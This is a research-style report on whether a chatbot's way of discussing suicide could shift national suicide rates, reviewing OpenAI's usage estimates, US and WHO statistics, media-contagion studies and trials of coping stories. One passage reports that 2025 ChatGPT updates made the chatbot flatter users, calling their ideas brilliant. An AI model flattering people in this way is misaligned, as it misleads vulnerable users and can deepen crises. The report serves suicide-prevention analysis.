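# Whether one widely used AI can change suicide rates through the way it talks

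## The question and the figures it starts from

Suicide is among the leading causes of death in many countries, and how people discuss it in public has some influence on how often it happens. Suicides tend to rise after heavy news coverage of a celebrity's suicide, while stories of people who came through a suicidal crisis seem to reduce them slightly. People now also discuss suicide privately with AI chatbots, on a very large scale. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people at the time, and OpenAI can change how ChatGPT answers them with a single update.

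### The comparison

A chatbot's *response style* is what it consistently asks, affirms, refuses, tells and recommends when people talk to it about suicide. The question is how a population's suicide rate would differ between one response style and another, or between a response style and no AI. The *suicide rate* is the number of suicide deaths per 100,000 people per year, usually adjusted for the population's age mix. A *rate ratio* is the rate under one condition divided by the rate under the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Pooled studies find a rise of about 13% after celebrity suicides, which is a ratio of 1.13.

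The comparison has to use the same population on both sides. People who bring suicidal thoughts to a chatbot differ from people who do not, and some turn to it because they are already in crisis. A higher death rate among them would therefore be weak evidence about the chatbot's effect. Comparing a country before and after an update keeps the population nearly constant, but much else changes between the two periods. Nobody can observe the rate that would have occurred under the other response style, so every study has to estimate it.

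Whether a chatbot raises or lowers the suicide rate can also depend on what it is compared with. In a hypothetical country of 340 million people, the suicide rate per 100,000 would be 14.0 without chatbots, 13.9 with a chatbot in style A and 13.7 with the same chatbot in style B. Style A lowers the rate compared with no AI but raises it by about 1.5%, or 680 deaths a year, compared with style B. A company choosing between two versions of its model needs the comparison of A with B, while a legislature deciding whether chatbots should discuss suicide at all needs the comparison with no AI.

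"No AI" covers several different situations. About half (50.3%) of the US adults who had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024 received any mental health treatment that year, according to *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026), from the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA). For the other half, the alternative to a chatbot might be a friend, a crisis line, a search engine or nobody. The same chatbot conversation could be better than some of these alternatives and worse than others.

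Media researchers have a name for each direction in which stories about suicide might move the suicide rate. The *Werther effect* is a rise in suicides after publicized suicides, attributed to imitation. The sociologist David Phillips named it in 1974 after the hero of Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose suicide some readers were thought to have imitated. The *Papageno effect* is a protective effect of stories in which someone copes with a suicidal crisis and survives; trials of such stories have found small reductions in suicidal thoughts. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues named it in 2010 after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who decides against suicide when three boys remind him of another way forward. These effects may not carry over to chatbots, because a conversation with a chatbot is about the user and changes with each message they write, while a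 news story is about someone else and is the same for every reader.

### One system and many helpers

Most help for people in crisis comes from many different people. Anyone in the US can call or text 988, the national Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, to reach a counselor at one of more than 200 local centers. The line received more than 19 million calls, texts and chats between its launch in July 2022 and October 2025, according to *Suicide Deaths* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research organization KFF. Some counselors ask about suicide more directly, others are quicker to suggest a next step, and one counselor's poor habit affects only that counselor's callers.

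A habit of speech can affect a national rate far more when it is present in every conversation than when it varies between counselors. If 10,000 counselors each have a manner that independently raises or lowers their callers' risk by around 10%, the typical effect on all callers together is 10% divided by 100, or 0.1%, because averaging independent deviations shrinks them by the square root of their number. If one system with a habit of the same size takes every conversation, the full 10% remains. Real counselors share training and protocols, so their habits cancel less completely than this, but the contrast is still large.

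The second difference is timing. Retraining thousands of counselors takes months or years, and some old habits remain. A company can replace a chatbot's default model much faster, and the change reaches everyone who uses it. OpenAI's changes in 2025 went in both directions. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a series of updates early that year that made ChatGPT talk more like a friend and confidant. The chatbot told users that it understood them and that their ideas were brilliant. OpenAI at first missed the scale of the disturbing conversations that followed, because its investigators were looking for other problems, such as fraud and foreign influence operations.

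By contrast, OpenAI estimated that the new model and added safeguards in its autumn update cut by 65% the rate of answers about suicide and self-harm that fell short of the company's own standards. It also began to reroute sensitive conversations from its other models to safer ones. The estimate doesn't directly measure what happened to the people who read the answers, but it does show that the way an AI answers can change substantially across a great many conversations within a few weeks.

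People who use the same model do not get identical replies, because each answer depends on the user's wording, on what came earlier in the conversation and partly on chance. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so two people using the same version on the same day may see different behavior. An update changes how often each kind of answer occurs, but it may not reach everyone on the same date if the company releases it in stages or leaves older models available. People also use chatbots from other companies that have not changed. Exposure is therefore less uniform than with a broadcast, but much more uniform than with thousands of separate helpers.

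### Thoughts, attempts and deaths in the United States

Far more people think about suicide than attempt it, and far more attempt it than die by it. *Suicidal ideation* means thinking about ending one's life, from passing thoughts to planning. In 2024 an estimated 14.3 million US adults seriously thought about suicide, 4.6 million made a plan and 2.2 million attempted it, according to *Suicide Data and Statistics*, a page of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That year 48,824 people died by suicide, which is one death for roughly every 290 adults who seriously thought about it and one for roughly every 45 who attempted it.

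These ratios are approximate because the first three numbers come from a survey of adults, while the last comes from death certificates and covers all ages. The survey excludes active-duty military personnel, homeless people outside shelters, and residents of institutions such as jails, nursing homes and mental hospitals (SAMHSA, *2025 Companion Infographic Report*, 2026). It also asks about plans and attempts whether or not the person reported serious thoughts, so some people counted as having planned or attempted suicide may not be counted among those with serious thoughts. SAMHSA (2026) has since published the figures for 2025, with adolescents counted separately.

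| In the past year | Adults, 2024 | Adults, 2025 | Ages 12–17, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious thoughts of suicide | 14.3 million | 13.9 million | 2.6 million |
| Made a plan | 4.6 million | 4.9 million | 1.3 million |
| Attempted suicide | 2.2 million | 2.3 million | 738,000 |

Among adults, the estimate for suicidal thoughts fell between the two years, while those for plans and attempts rose slightly. Sampling error may account for some of this, but suicidal thoughts are also not a reliable stand-in for deaths. Women in the United States are more likely than men to attempt suicide, yet men die by suicide at about four times the rate of women, according to KFF. A chatbot that reduced suicidal thoughts by 10% would not necessarily reduce deaths by 10%, since the people whose thoughts it eased might not be those at greatest risk of dying.

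US suicide deaths reached their highest recorded number in 2022 and then fell for two years. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) gives the final totals and age-adjusted rates for 2022 and 2023. The 2025 total is still provisional, and two counts differ on whether it rose or fell from 2024. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reported 48,789 deaths in the records available on May 10, 2026, 35 fewer than in 2024. By September, KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reported a rise of nearly 250.

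| Year | Suicide deaths | Age-adjusted rate per 100,000 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 49,476 | 14.2 | Final |
| 2023 | 49,316 | 14.1 | Final |
| 2024 | 48,824 | 13.7 | Final |
| 2025 | 48,789 (May count); about 49,070 (September count) | – | Provisional |

The later count is probably more accurate. Some causes of death take a long time to investigate, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that the provisional count of all deaths for 2024 was also slightly below the final one. So the best current estimate is a rise of about 0.5% in 2025. The two counts differ by about 0.6% of the total, so late paperwork alone could make an effect of that size appear or disappear. Final figures usually come out 11 months after the year ends. Emergency-department records, the basis of *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, are a faster but less direct measure.

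To calculate an age-adjusted rate, statisticians average the rates for each age group using the age mix of a fixed standard population, which for the US is that of 2000. This prevents an aging population from looking like a change in risk. The adjusted rate for 2024 is 13.7, while the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) gives a crude rate, deaths divided by population, of 14.4. Because the two differ by 5%, comparing one year's crude rate with another year's adjusted rate would show a large effect that did not exist.

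Annual suicide deaths also varied considerably before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Garnett and Zehner report that deaths fell by 3.2% from 2019 to 2020 and rose by 4.8% the year after. The totals can also hide opposing trends. Since 2022, deaths by the most common method have risen to a record while deaths by all other methods have fallen. KFF adds that part of that fall may reflect an undercount, if some suicides were recorded as accidents.

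Among people aged 12 to 25, serious thoughts of suicide, suicide plans and suicide attempts all declined between 2021 and 2025, according to SAMHSA. Chatbots spread during those years, so the national figures show no sign of a large harm to young people. A smaller harm is still possible, because the decline might have been steeper or shallower without chatbots.

The latest global estimate is older. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* puts suicide deaths in 2021 at 727,000, or 1.1% of all deaths, and WHO's *World Suicide Prevention Day 2026* (2026) still uses that total. Deaths rose from 703,000 in 2019, but the age-standardized rate fell from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000, according to *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) from the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP). A growing population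 can have more deaths at a lower rate, so the comparison between response styles uses rates.

### How many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide

The figure of 1.2 million people a week is 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, a total that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier in October 2025, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes hints and thoughts without a plan, so dividing one by the other does not show how much each person writes.

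To produce the estimates, OpenAI defined in detail what counts as a sensitive conversation and applied the definitions to ordinary ChatGPT traffic. It called the result an initial analysis that might "change materially" as its methods and users change. The main difficulty is that such conversations are rare. A detection system that catches most of them will also flag some of the vastly more numerous harmless ones, such as those about a novelist's draft or a student's question.

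Suppose that 1,000 out of a million users show suicidal intent, or 0.10%. A system that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else will flag about 1,300 people in total, or 0.13%. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else instead, the total rises to 0.18%. OpenAI published neither its rate of false alarms nor its rate of misses, so the true share could be above or below 0.15%.

OpenAI's estimate is at least of a believable size, judging by a rough check against the US survey. About 1.8% of adults made a suicide plan in 2025. If each of them had told ChatGPT about it in only one week of the year, about 0.035% of users would do so in any given week. OpenAI's figure is about four times that, which would fit if people who make plans mention them in four different weeks on average. The gap could also come from false alarms or from users being younger than the adult population as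 a whole.

ABC7 News reported another figure from the same announcement less accurately, saying that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. The 9% comes from a test of more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. The new model met the company's standards in 91% of them, and OpenAI states that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate than the one from October 2025, which lacks several things needed to calculate deaths. It covers users worldwide and gives no separate figure for the United States. It counts people by the week, and many of the same people return, so multiplying by 52 would greatly overstate the number in a year. It also misses people who are at risk but never tell ChatGPT, and people who confide in a different chatbot.

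## How much publicized suicides raise suicide rates

News coverage is the longest record of what happens when the same words about suicide reach millions of people at once. Researchers have compared this coverage with death statistics since the 1970s. Their estimates range from no detectable effect for ordinary articles to a rise in suicides of more than 10% after a famous entertainer's suicide.

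### Phillips's comparison

For much of the twentieth century, sociologists followed Émile Durkheim, who argued in 1897 that imitation might sway a few people close to someone who died by suicide but could not change a national rate. In *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974), Phillips tested this using suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967. He estimated how many suicides the United States would have had without a story by averaging the counts for the same month one year earlier and one year later.

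Two such stories appeared in the first days of November 1965, for example, and 1,710 people died by suicide that month. The count was 1,639 in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966, an average of 1,652, so the excess was 58. Comparing November only with other Novembers removes the effect of season, and averaging the years before and after removes any steady trend.

Suicides exceeded the expected number in 26 of the 33 months that Phillips examined. If the stories made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about 7 times in 10,000. The figures in his table add up to about 1,300 more suicides than the nearly 50,000 expected, an average rise of only 2.6%. The largest rise came after Marilyn Monroe's death in 1962, at 12% in the United States and 10% in England and Wales.

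Several findings suggested imitation. Suicides rose after a story but not in the month before it, and they rose more the longer the New York *Daily News* kept the story on its front page. Grief was an unlikely explanation, because suicides rose after the deaths of only five of eight US presidents, about what chance would produce. Phillips also found no dip in the following months, as he would have expected if the stories had only hastened deaths by a month or two. He could not rule out that the stories hastened some deaths by longer.

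Under his method, the effect of a year-long recession would look like the effect of the stories that appeared during it. Wasserman, in *Imitation and Suicide* (1984), extended the data to 1977 and controlled for season, unemployment and war. The link between front-page stories and national suicides then disappeared, except when the person who died was a celebrity.

### The pooled estimates

The most thorough summary of the later research is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues. They found 31 usable studies and based their main results on the 20 with the lower risk of bias, some of which contributed to more than one result. The range after each rate ratio is its 95% confidence interval, roughly the values that fit the data.

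| What the media reported | Deaths counted | Studies | Rate ratio | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08–1.18) | 28 days |
| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18–1.44) | 28 days |
| Suicide in general, per additional article | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997–1.008) | 1 day |

A rise of 13% that lasts 28 days adds about 1% to a year's deaths if no dip follows. The 13% is an average of very different events. The ratio was 1.17 in studies of entertainers and 1.08 in studies of other celebrities, some of whom were regional politicians few people would have recognized. Three of the 14 studies were about the actor Robin Williams, and keeping only one of them lowers the overall ratio to 1.10. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues write that there is no single true effect, because the effect depends heavily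 on who died and how the media covered the death.

The result for general reporting is more relevant to a chatbot that discusses suicide than the result for celebrity suicides. General reporting includes any article about suicide, from accounts of deaths to discussions of prevention. Each additional article coincided with 0.2% more suicides, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. These studies therefore don't support the idea that merely mentioning suicide is dangerous.

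The five studies do not show that every way of mentioning suicide is safe. None of them sorted articles by quality, so harmful and protective articles may have cancelled out. The estimate is also for a single article. If the effects of articles multiply, ten more could mean anything from a 3% fall to an 8% rise in suicides.

Heavy coverage of suicides may raise suicide rates even when nobody famous has died. In *The Impact of Hyper Media Coverage on Suicide*, Gundlach and Stack attributed 89 additional suicides to a burst of coverage of ordinary people's suicides in New York City in 1913 and 1914. The effect appeared only above a certain amount of coverage and stopped growing above a higher amount.

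### The months after Robin Williams's death

Robin Williams died by suicide on August 11, 2014. Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018), in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, estimated the effect of his death on US suicides with an interrupted time series. They used monthly counts from January 1999 to July 2014 to predict the number of suicides in the following months, then compared the prediction with the actual number.

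Their model first calculates the difference between each month's count and the count for the same month a year earlier, which removes the seasonal pattern. It then takes the month-to-month change in those differences, which removes a steady trend. What remains is mostly noise, but an unusually high month still helps somewhat to predict the next month and the same month a year later. The model estimates how much weight to give such unusual months and uses them to forecast the months after July 2014.

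| 2014 | Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Excess | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 3,586 | 4,003 | 417 | 11.6% |
| September | 3,445 | 4,031 | 586 | 17.0% |
| October | 3,434 | 3,788 | 354 | 10.3% |
| November | 3,195 | 3,476 | 281 | 8.8% |
| December | 3,188 | 3,392 | 204 | 6.4% |
| All five months | 16,849 | 18,690 | 1,841 | 10.9% |

Fink and colleagues report an overall increase of 9.85%, but they divided the excess deaths by the observed deaths. Dividing by the expected deaths, the denominator in a rate ratio, gives 10.9%.

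The same kind of forecast for the last five months of 2013 matched the actual counts well, so the model does not produce an excess every autumn. About three quarters of the excess in 2014 involved the method Williams had used. Deaths by that method were 32% above the forecast, while deaths by all other methods were 3% above it. Since deaths by other methods did not decline, the excess can't consist only of people who would otherwise have died by another method. Of 63 US press articles about Williams' death, 46% described the method and 11% told readers where to find help, according to *Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States*.

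How much of the excess the coverage caused is less certain. Monthly suicides stayed near the top of the forecast range throughout 2015, long after most of the stories had stopped. The coverage may have had a lasting effect, but the national trend may also have steepened at about the same time for other reasons, in which case some of the 1,841 deaths would have happened anyway. The estimate also depends heavily on the baseline. Phillips's method of averaging the years on either side would raise the expected number for August 2014 from 3,586 to 3,746, because August 2015 was also high. The excess for that month would then fall from 417 to 257.

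Studies in Canada and Australia found that suicides rose by about 10% after Williams's death, but *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* (Pitman, Fink and Whitley, 2021) did not. It used a similar model, which predicted 1,949 suicides from August to December. The actual number was 2,051, about 5% more, which was within the range of chance. This does not rule out an effect. England and Wales have only about 400 suicides a month, and the forecast range for October was 355 to 435, so a true rise of 10% could easily go unnoticed in a single month.

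Williams's death may also have had less effect in Britain. He was somewhat less popular there, judging by cinema takings for *Mrs. Doubtfire*, which were $0.55 per person, compared with $0.84 in the US and Canada. British reporting may have been more restrained, although British journalists drew strong criticism from their peers for sensational coverage. Pitman and colleagues add that coroners were increasingly recording a narrative of the circumstances instead of a verdict of suicide, which could have left some suicides out of the statistics.

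### Daily counts and unselected cases in South Korea

Monthly figures cannot show whether suicides rose just before or just after the news. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, used daily suicide counts from South Korea, where 13 celebrity suicides received heavy coverage between 2005 and 2018. They controlled for season, day of the week, weather, share prices, unemployment and other factors.

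Suicides were 16.4% higher than expected on the first day after the news, a rise that is barely statistically significant on its own. They were 28.8% higher on the fourth day, and averaged 19.3% above the expected level over ten days and 14.1% over forty. Over the ten days, suicides rose by about a third among women and among people under 30, compared with 12.5% among men.

The Korean data also allowed direct tests of other explanations. Suicides did not rise in the ten days before the news. Nor did they rise after ten other celebrities died of illness or in accidents, which makes general grief an unlikely cause. Ha and Yang also found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if each celebrity suicide had happened 30, 60 or 90 days later.

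However, they included only celebrities whose deaths had produced more than 300 online news reports. Researchers who study a single celebrity may be even more selective, because they tend to pick a death that already seems to have had an impact. Fu and Chan (2013) tried to avoid this in *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* by searching the archives of major Korean media for every suicide of an entertainer from 2003 to 2009. They found 13, but three happened in the same week and were counted as one, which left 11 incidents to test.

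Suicides rose significantly after only three of the 11 cases. Of the other eight estimates, four were positive and four negative. The week with three deaths had by far the largest effect, about 149 additional suicides, and the rise lasted nine weeks. Light coverage may explain several of the null results, but not all of them. Suicides did not rise significantly after the death of the actress who received the most coverage, more than 2,500 stories in a week. Fu and Chan suggest that people may have been less likely to identify with her because of how the public viewed her death, which the press had linked to a scandal.

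A figure such as 13% or 19% is therefore best read as the effect of a prominent death that many people cared about. The typical entertainer's suicide probably has a smaller effect.

### A model of contagion

Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, went beyond counting excess deaths and modeled how suicidal thoughts might spread. They adapted the kind of model that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. It has three states:

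- *B* is the number of people who are not thinking about suicide.
- *I* is the number of people who are.
- *R* is the public's awareness of people who have died by suicide. Each death adds to it, and it fades as memories do.

People move from *B* to *I* for reasons of their own or through contagion, and most later move back. Three contact rates control the contagion. β (beta) measures how readily people who are thinking about suicide pass such thoughts to people who are not. ε (epsilon) measures how readily awareness of past suicides does the same. τ (tau) measures how much that awareness raises the risk of death among people who already have suicidal thoughts. In a population of *N* people, the model gives these daily numbers:

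- People who begin to think about suicide through contagion: (β*I* + ε*R*) × *B*/*N*
- Deaths by suicide: (γ + τ*R*/*N*) × *I*

Here γ (gamma) is the risk of death from causes other than contagion. Shaman and colleagues first looked for values at which the number of people in each state stays constant. For the United States in 2013 and 2014, they found about 15.4 million people with suicidal thoughts and 7.5 deaths a day per million of them, which is 115 deaths a day, or about 42,000 a year. They then held everything else fixed and estimated the three contact rates from weekly counts of suicide deaths and calls to the national crisis line, using the calls to indicate how many people were having suicidal thoughts.

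After Williams's death, τ tripled, β rose tenfold and ε rose more than a thousandfold. All three were back to normal after two weeks. The increases in ε and τ were about half as large in June 2018, when the designer Kate Spade and the chef Anthony Bourdain died within three days of each other.

A two-week burst can be consistent with the five months of excess deaths that Fink and colleagues found. In the model, about 0.5% of people with suicidal thoughts stop having them each day, so the thoughts last around 200 days on average. People who began to think about suicide during those two weeks would remain at higher risk for months.

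The model depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of all suicides come from contagion. Shaman and colleagues chose this figure rather than estimating it. They took it from a study in which clusters accounted for between 0.8% and 10.3% of suicides among young people. They acknowledge that a cluster is not the same as contagion and that their model covers all ages, not just young people. They report that changing the fixed values did not alter their main results.

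The two-week duration is also less certain than it looks. The researchers estimated weekly deaths by interpolating monthly totals, so the precise timing must come largely from the calls. But calls can also rise because the media publicize the phone number. Users would encounter a chatbot's response style every week, so neither the size nor the length of this burst applies directly to it.

### Whether better reporting saves lives

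If coverage can raise suicides, changing the coverage should lower them. The best-known evidence comes from Vienna, where suicides on the subway rose sharply from 1984 to mid-1987. The Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention then wrote guidelines for the media, and the media agreed not to report suicides (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994, *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway*). Subway suicides fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed low for five years. Suicides and attempts together fell from 19 in the first half of that year to 3 in the second, according to the review *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting*, found that the number was still low in 1996.

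Chance alone would rarely produce a fall from 19 to 3. But the campaign began at the end of a steep rise, and unusually high numbers often fall back by themselves. The numbers are also small. Niederkrotenthaler's *Predictors of suicide and suicide attempt in subway stations* reports 185 suicides in Vienna's subway between 1979 and 2009, or about six a year. Sonneck and colleagues did not find that clusters of suicides coincided with particular press reports. However, *Suicide epidemics* notes that a later interrupted time series supported the link with the guidelines.

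The Vienna case is weaker evidence that wording matters, because newspapers there changed both how much they reported on suicides and how they wrote about them. An agreement to stop covering cases resembles a chatbot that declines to discuss suicide as much as it resembles one that discusses it more carefully.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether careful reporting limits the rise. In South Korea, Ha and Yang found a smaller rise after celebrity suicides once the government had issued reporting guidelines in 2013, although they were comparing the deaths of different celebrities. Suicides in the Seattle area barely changed after the musician Kurt Cobain died in 1994, and Fink and colleagues suggest that restrained coverage helped. But suicides in Canada and Australia rose by about 10% after Williams's death, even though, as Pitman and colleagues note, both countries had successfully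 worked to improve reporting.

### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

On March 31, 2017, Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama series about a teenage girl's suicide. Like a chatbot update, it reached a very large audience from a known date. According to a summary by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues found 195 more suicides than expected among US boys aged 10 to 17 over the next nine months, but no similar increase among girls. A 2019 analysis by Niederkrotenthaler's team, cited by Shaman and colleagues, also linked the release to an increase in youth suicides.

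Daniel Romer, the Annenberg center's research director, reanalyzed Bridge's data in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020). He objected that a story about a girl should affect girls more than boys, and that the original analysis had not allowed for the strong upward trend in suicide, especially among boys. He also found a rise among boys in April, but an equally large rise had occurred in March, before the series was released, and he found none in later months. Among girls he found a small rise in April that could have been chance. Romer concluded that it was hard to tell from monthly rates whether the series had done harm.

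Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Formal Comment* that Romer's criticisms did not justify a reanalysis. They pointed out that his estimate for boys in April was statistically significant, though he did not mention this in his abstract. They also argued that Netflix had been showing trailers to young people in March, which could explain the early rise. According to a later Annenberg account, Romer answered that concern about contagion from the series did not appear until April.

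Romer accepts that media can affect suicide rates in general. In 2006 he and two colleagues found that news coverage of suicide led to further suicides in six US cities, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Coverage that Kills*. He objects to the claim about *13 Reasons Why* because suicides were already rising, and the estimate depends on how an analyst models that rise. Bridge and Romer disagreed even though they used the same data on deaths and the same release date, and analysts of a chatbot update could face the same problem.

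### Why people might imitate a suicide

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues give three possible explanations for the rise after publicized suicides. One is *identification*, in which people see themselves in the person who died, or admire that person, and come to see suicide as an answer to their own problems. This fits the larger effect of entertainers' deaths and Ha and Yang's finding that Koreans responded more strongly to the suicides of celebrities of their own sex.

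Another explanation is *normalization*, the idea that repeated coverage makes suicide seem an acceptable way to deal with difficulties. This is the hardest of the three to test because studies of death rates do not measure what people consider acceptable. If it were correct, general reporting on suicide should also have some effect, but the pooled studies did not detect one.

The third is *method awareness*. Coverage brings a particular method to mind, and people already considering suicide become more likely to choose it. The clearest evidence is the 30% rise in deaths by the reported method. Method awareness probably does not explain the whole effect, because total suicides rise too. But it could explain part of that increase if the reported method is deadlier than the one a person would otherwise have used.

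Reporting guidelines address these mechanisms fairly directly. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* sorts the guidelines' recommendations into four groups: details of the method, details of the place, features that encourage readers to identify with the person who died, and the prominence of the story. This does not show whether the same mechanisms operate in a dialogue.

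### Doubts about the size of the effect

Most researchers accept that imitation occurs. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a 2026 paper that searched the literature up to September of that year, still treats suicide as the best-established case of imitation through the media. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers, of which 69 reported a harmful effect, 16 no effect, 9 mixed results and 4 a protective effect. But this count does not measure the size of the effect, and it can mislead if journals are more likely to publish positive findings.

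When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues plotted the celebrity studies by effect size and precision, studies with small or null effects seemed to be missing, and a formal test for such a gap was statistically significant. If those studies exist but remain unpublished, the average rate ratio of 1.13 is too high, though the researchers note that other things can produce the same pattern. They also think the average may understate the effect of the most famous people's suicides, because it includes many minor figures.

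Results can depend on the years studied as well as on the celebrities. Phillips and Carstensen, in *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986), counted 1,666 suicides among American teenagers in the week after 38 television stories from 1973 to 1979, compared with the 1,555 they expected. Kessler, Downey and Milavsky (1988) extended the period to 1984 and found no significant association. In the years they added, teenage suicides fell after such stories.

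Nearly all of these studies are also *ecological*, meaning that they compare whole populations rather than individuals. They show that more people died after the coverage, but not that those people had seen it. A hospital study in South Korea, cited by Fu and Chan, gives more direct evidence. Among people who had attempted suicide after a celebrity's death, 89% had seen reports of the death, and about a quarter of those said the news had influenced them. This evidence is still uncertain, because people cannot always tell what influenced them and the study could not include anyone who had died.

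## How much coping stories lower risk

A *coping story* is a first-person account of getting through a suicidal crisis without acting on it. In randomized trials, such stories slightly reduced suicidal thoughts for a short time, mainly in people who were already vulnerable. It is much less certain whether they also prevent deaths. The evidence on deaths comes mostly from a study of Austrian newspapers and a study of an American hit song.

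### The newspaper study that named the effect

Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, collected articles that mentioned suicide in Austria's 11 largest newspapers in the first half of 2005. After excluding articles that used the word as a metaphor, dealt with suicide bombings or mentioned suicide only in passing, they had 497. For each article, they recorded the main subject and any features that media guidelines describe as harmful or protective, such as repeating a myth about suicide or giving a helpline number.

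For each article, the researchers compared suicide rates in the region where the newspaper was widely read. They compared the week starting at publication with the week starting 14 days earlier. They skipped the week in between because television or the internet might already have reported the story.

The researchers sorted the articles into four types using *latent class analysis*, a statistical method that groups items whose features tend to occur together.

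| Type of article | Typical content | Average change in weekly suicides per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide case | A death by suicide, in a short item | +0.03 |
| Mastery of crisis | A person who had suicidal thoughts but did not act on them | −0.08 |
| Epidemiological facts | Research and statistics, often with several separate suicides | +0.14 |
| Expert opinion | Experts, prevention programs and helpline contacts | +0.13 |

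Suicides fell only after the "mastery of crisis" articles, which made up 8.8% of the sample, or a little over 40 articles. The correlation between this type of article and the change in the suicide rate after publication was −0.11, so these articles accounted for only about 1% of the variation in that change.

The result is also fragile. The researchers tested about 45 features one by one, and about two of them would look statistically significant by chance. Articles that appeared in the same region in the same week share nearly the same outcome, so the 497 articles carry less information than 497 independent ones would.

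Suicides rose slightly after articles that gave a helpline's contact details or quoted experts, a finding that fits poorly with the guidelines. Neither link remained significant once the researchers controlled for the articles' other features. They suspect that sensational material in the same articles, such as talk of a suicide epidemic, caused the rise.

### The pooled trials

*Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) is the best summary of the randomized evidence. It uses the individual records of 2,350 participants in eight trials, six from Austria and two from Australia. In each trial, some participants read or watched material about overcoming suicidal thoughts, while a control group received material of similar length and style on an unrelated subject, such as vaccination or the Boy Scouts.

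The main analysis covered the 633 participants in the six personal-story trials who were vulnerable to suicide at the start, 569 of whom provided data afterwards. In the table, a negative number for suicidal thoughts means fewer than in the control group, and a positive number for willingness to seek help means more.

| Outcome, participants and material | Trials | People followed up | Standardized difference (95% interval) |
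|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts: vulnerable people, personal stories (main analysis) | 6 | 569 | −0.22 (−0.39 to −0.04) |
| Suicidal thoughts: all participants, personal stories | 6 | 1,138 | −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.11) |
| Suicidal thoughts: vulnerable people, including material from experts and peers | 8 | 876 | −0.13 (−0.28 to 0.01) |
| Help-seeking: vulnerable people, personal stories | 4 | 362 | 0.14 (−0.15 to 0.43) |

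Only the first of these results is statistically significant, so the evidence of a benefit depends heavily on the choice to focus on vulnerable people. The researchers made that choice after registering their study plan. It is reasonable, since prevention has to reach these people and earlier trials had suggested that they benefit most. But "vulnerable" is a broad label, which in four of the eight trials meant anyone who scored above the median on a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. Members of the team had also run all eight trials, although independent raters judged none to be at high risk of bias.

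Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues say the benefit lasts up to four weeks, which somewhat overstates the evidence. Only one trial in the main analysis followed people for that long, and the difference in suicidal thoughts was practically zero (−0.02). It tested *Man Up*, a three-hour documentary that encourages men to seek help, and the men did become more willing to do so. A 2026 review, *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, covers the *Man Up* trial and four other randomized trials that measured suicidal thoughts, and none of the five showed a significant reduction.

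The *Man Up* trial was also the only one of the six to use a standard questionnaire on suicidal ideation. In four of the others, people rated on a questionnaire how important various reasons for staying alive were to them, and low ratings were counted as a sign of suicidal thinking. The sixth used a computer test of automatic associations. Most of the evidence therefore shows only that coping stories strengthen vulnerable people's reasons for living, for up to a week.

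### What a difference of 0.22 means

A standardized difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.22 means a random person from the story group has fewer suicidal thoughts than a random person from the control group 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the stories had no effect.

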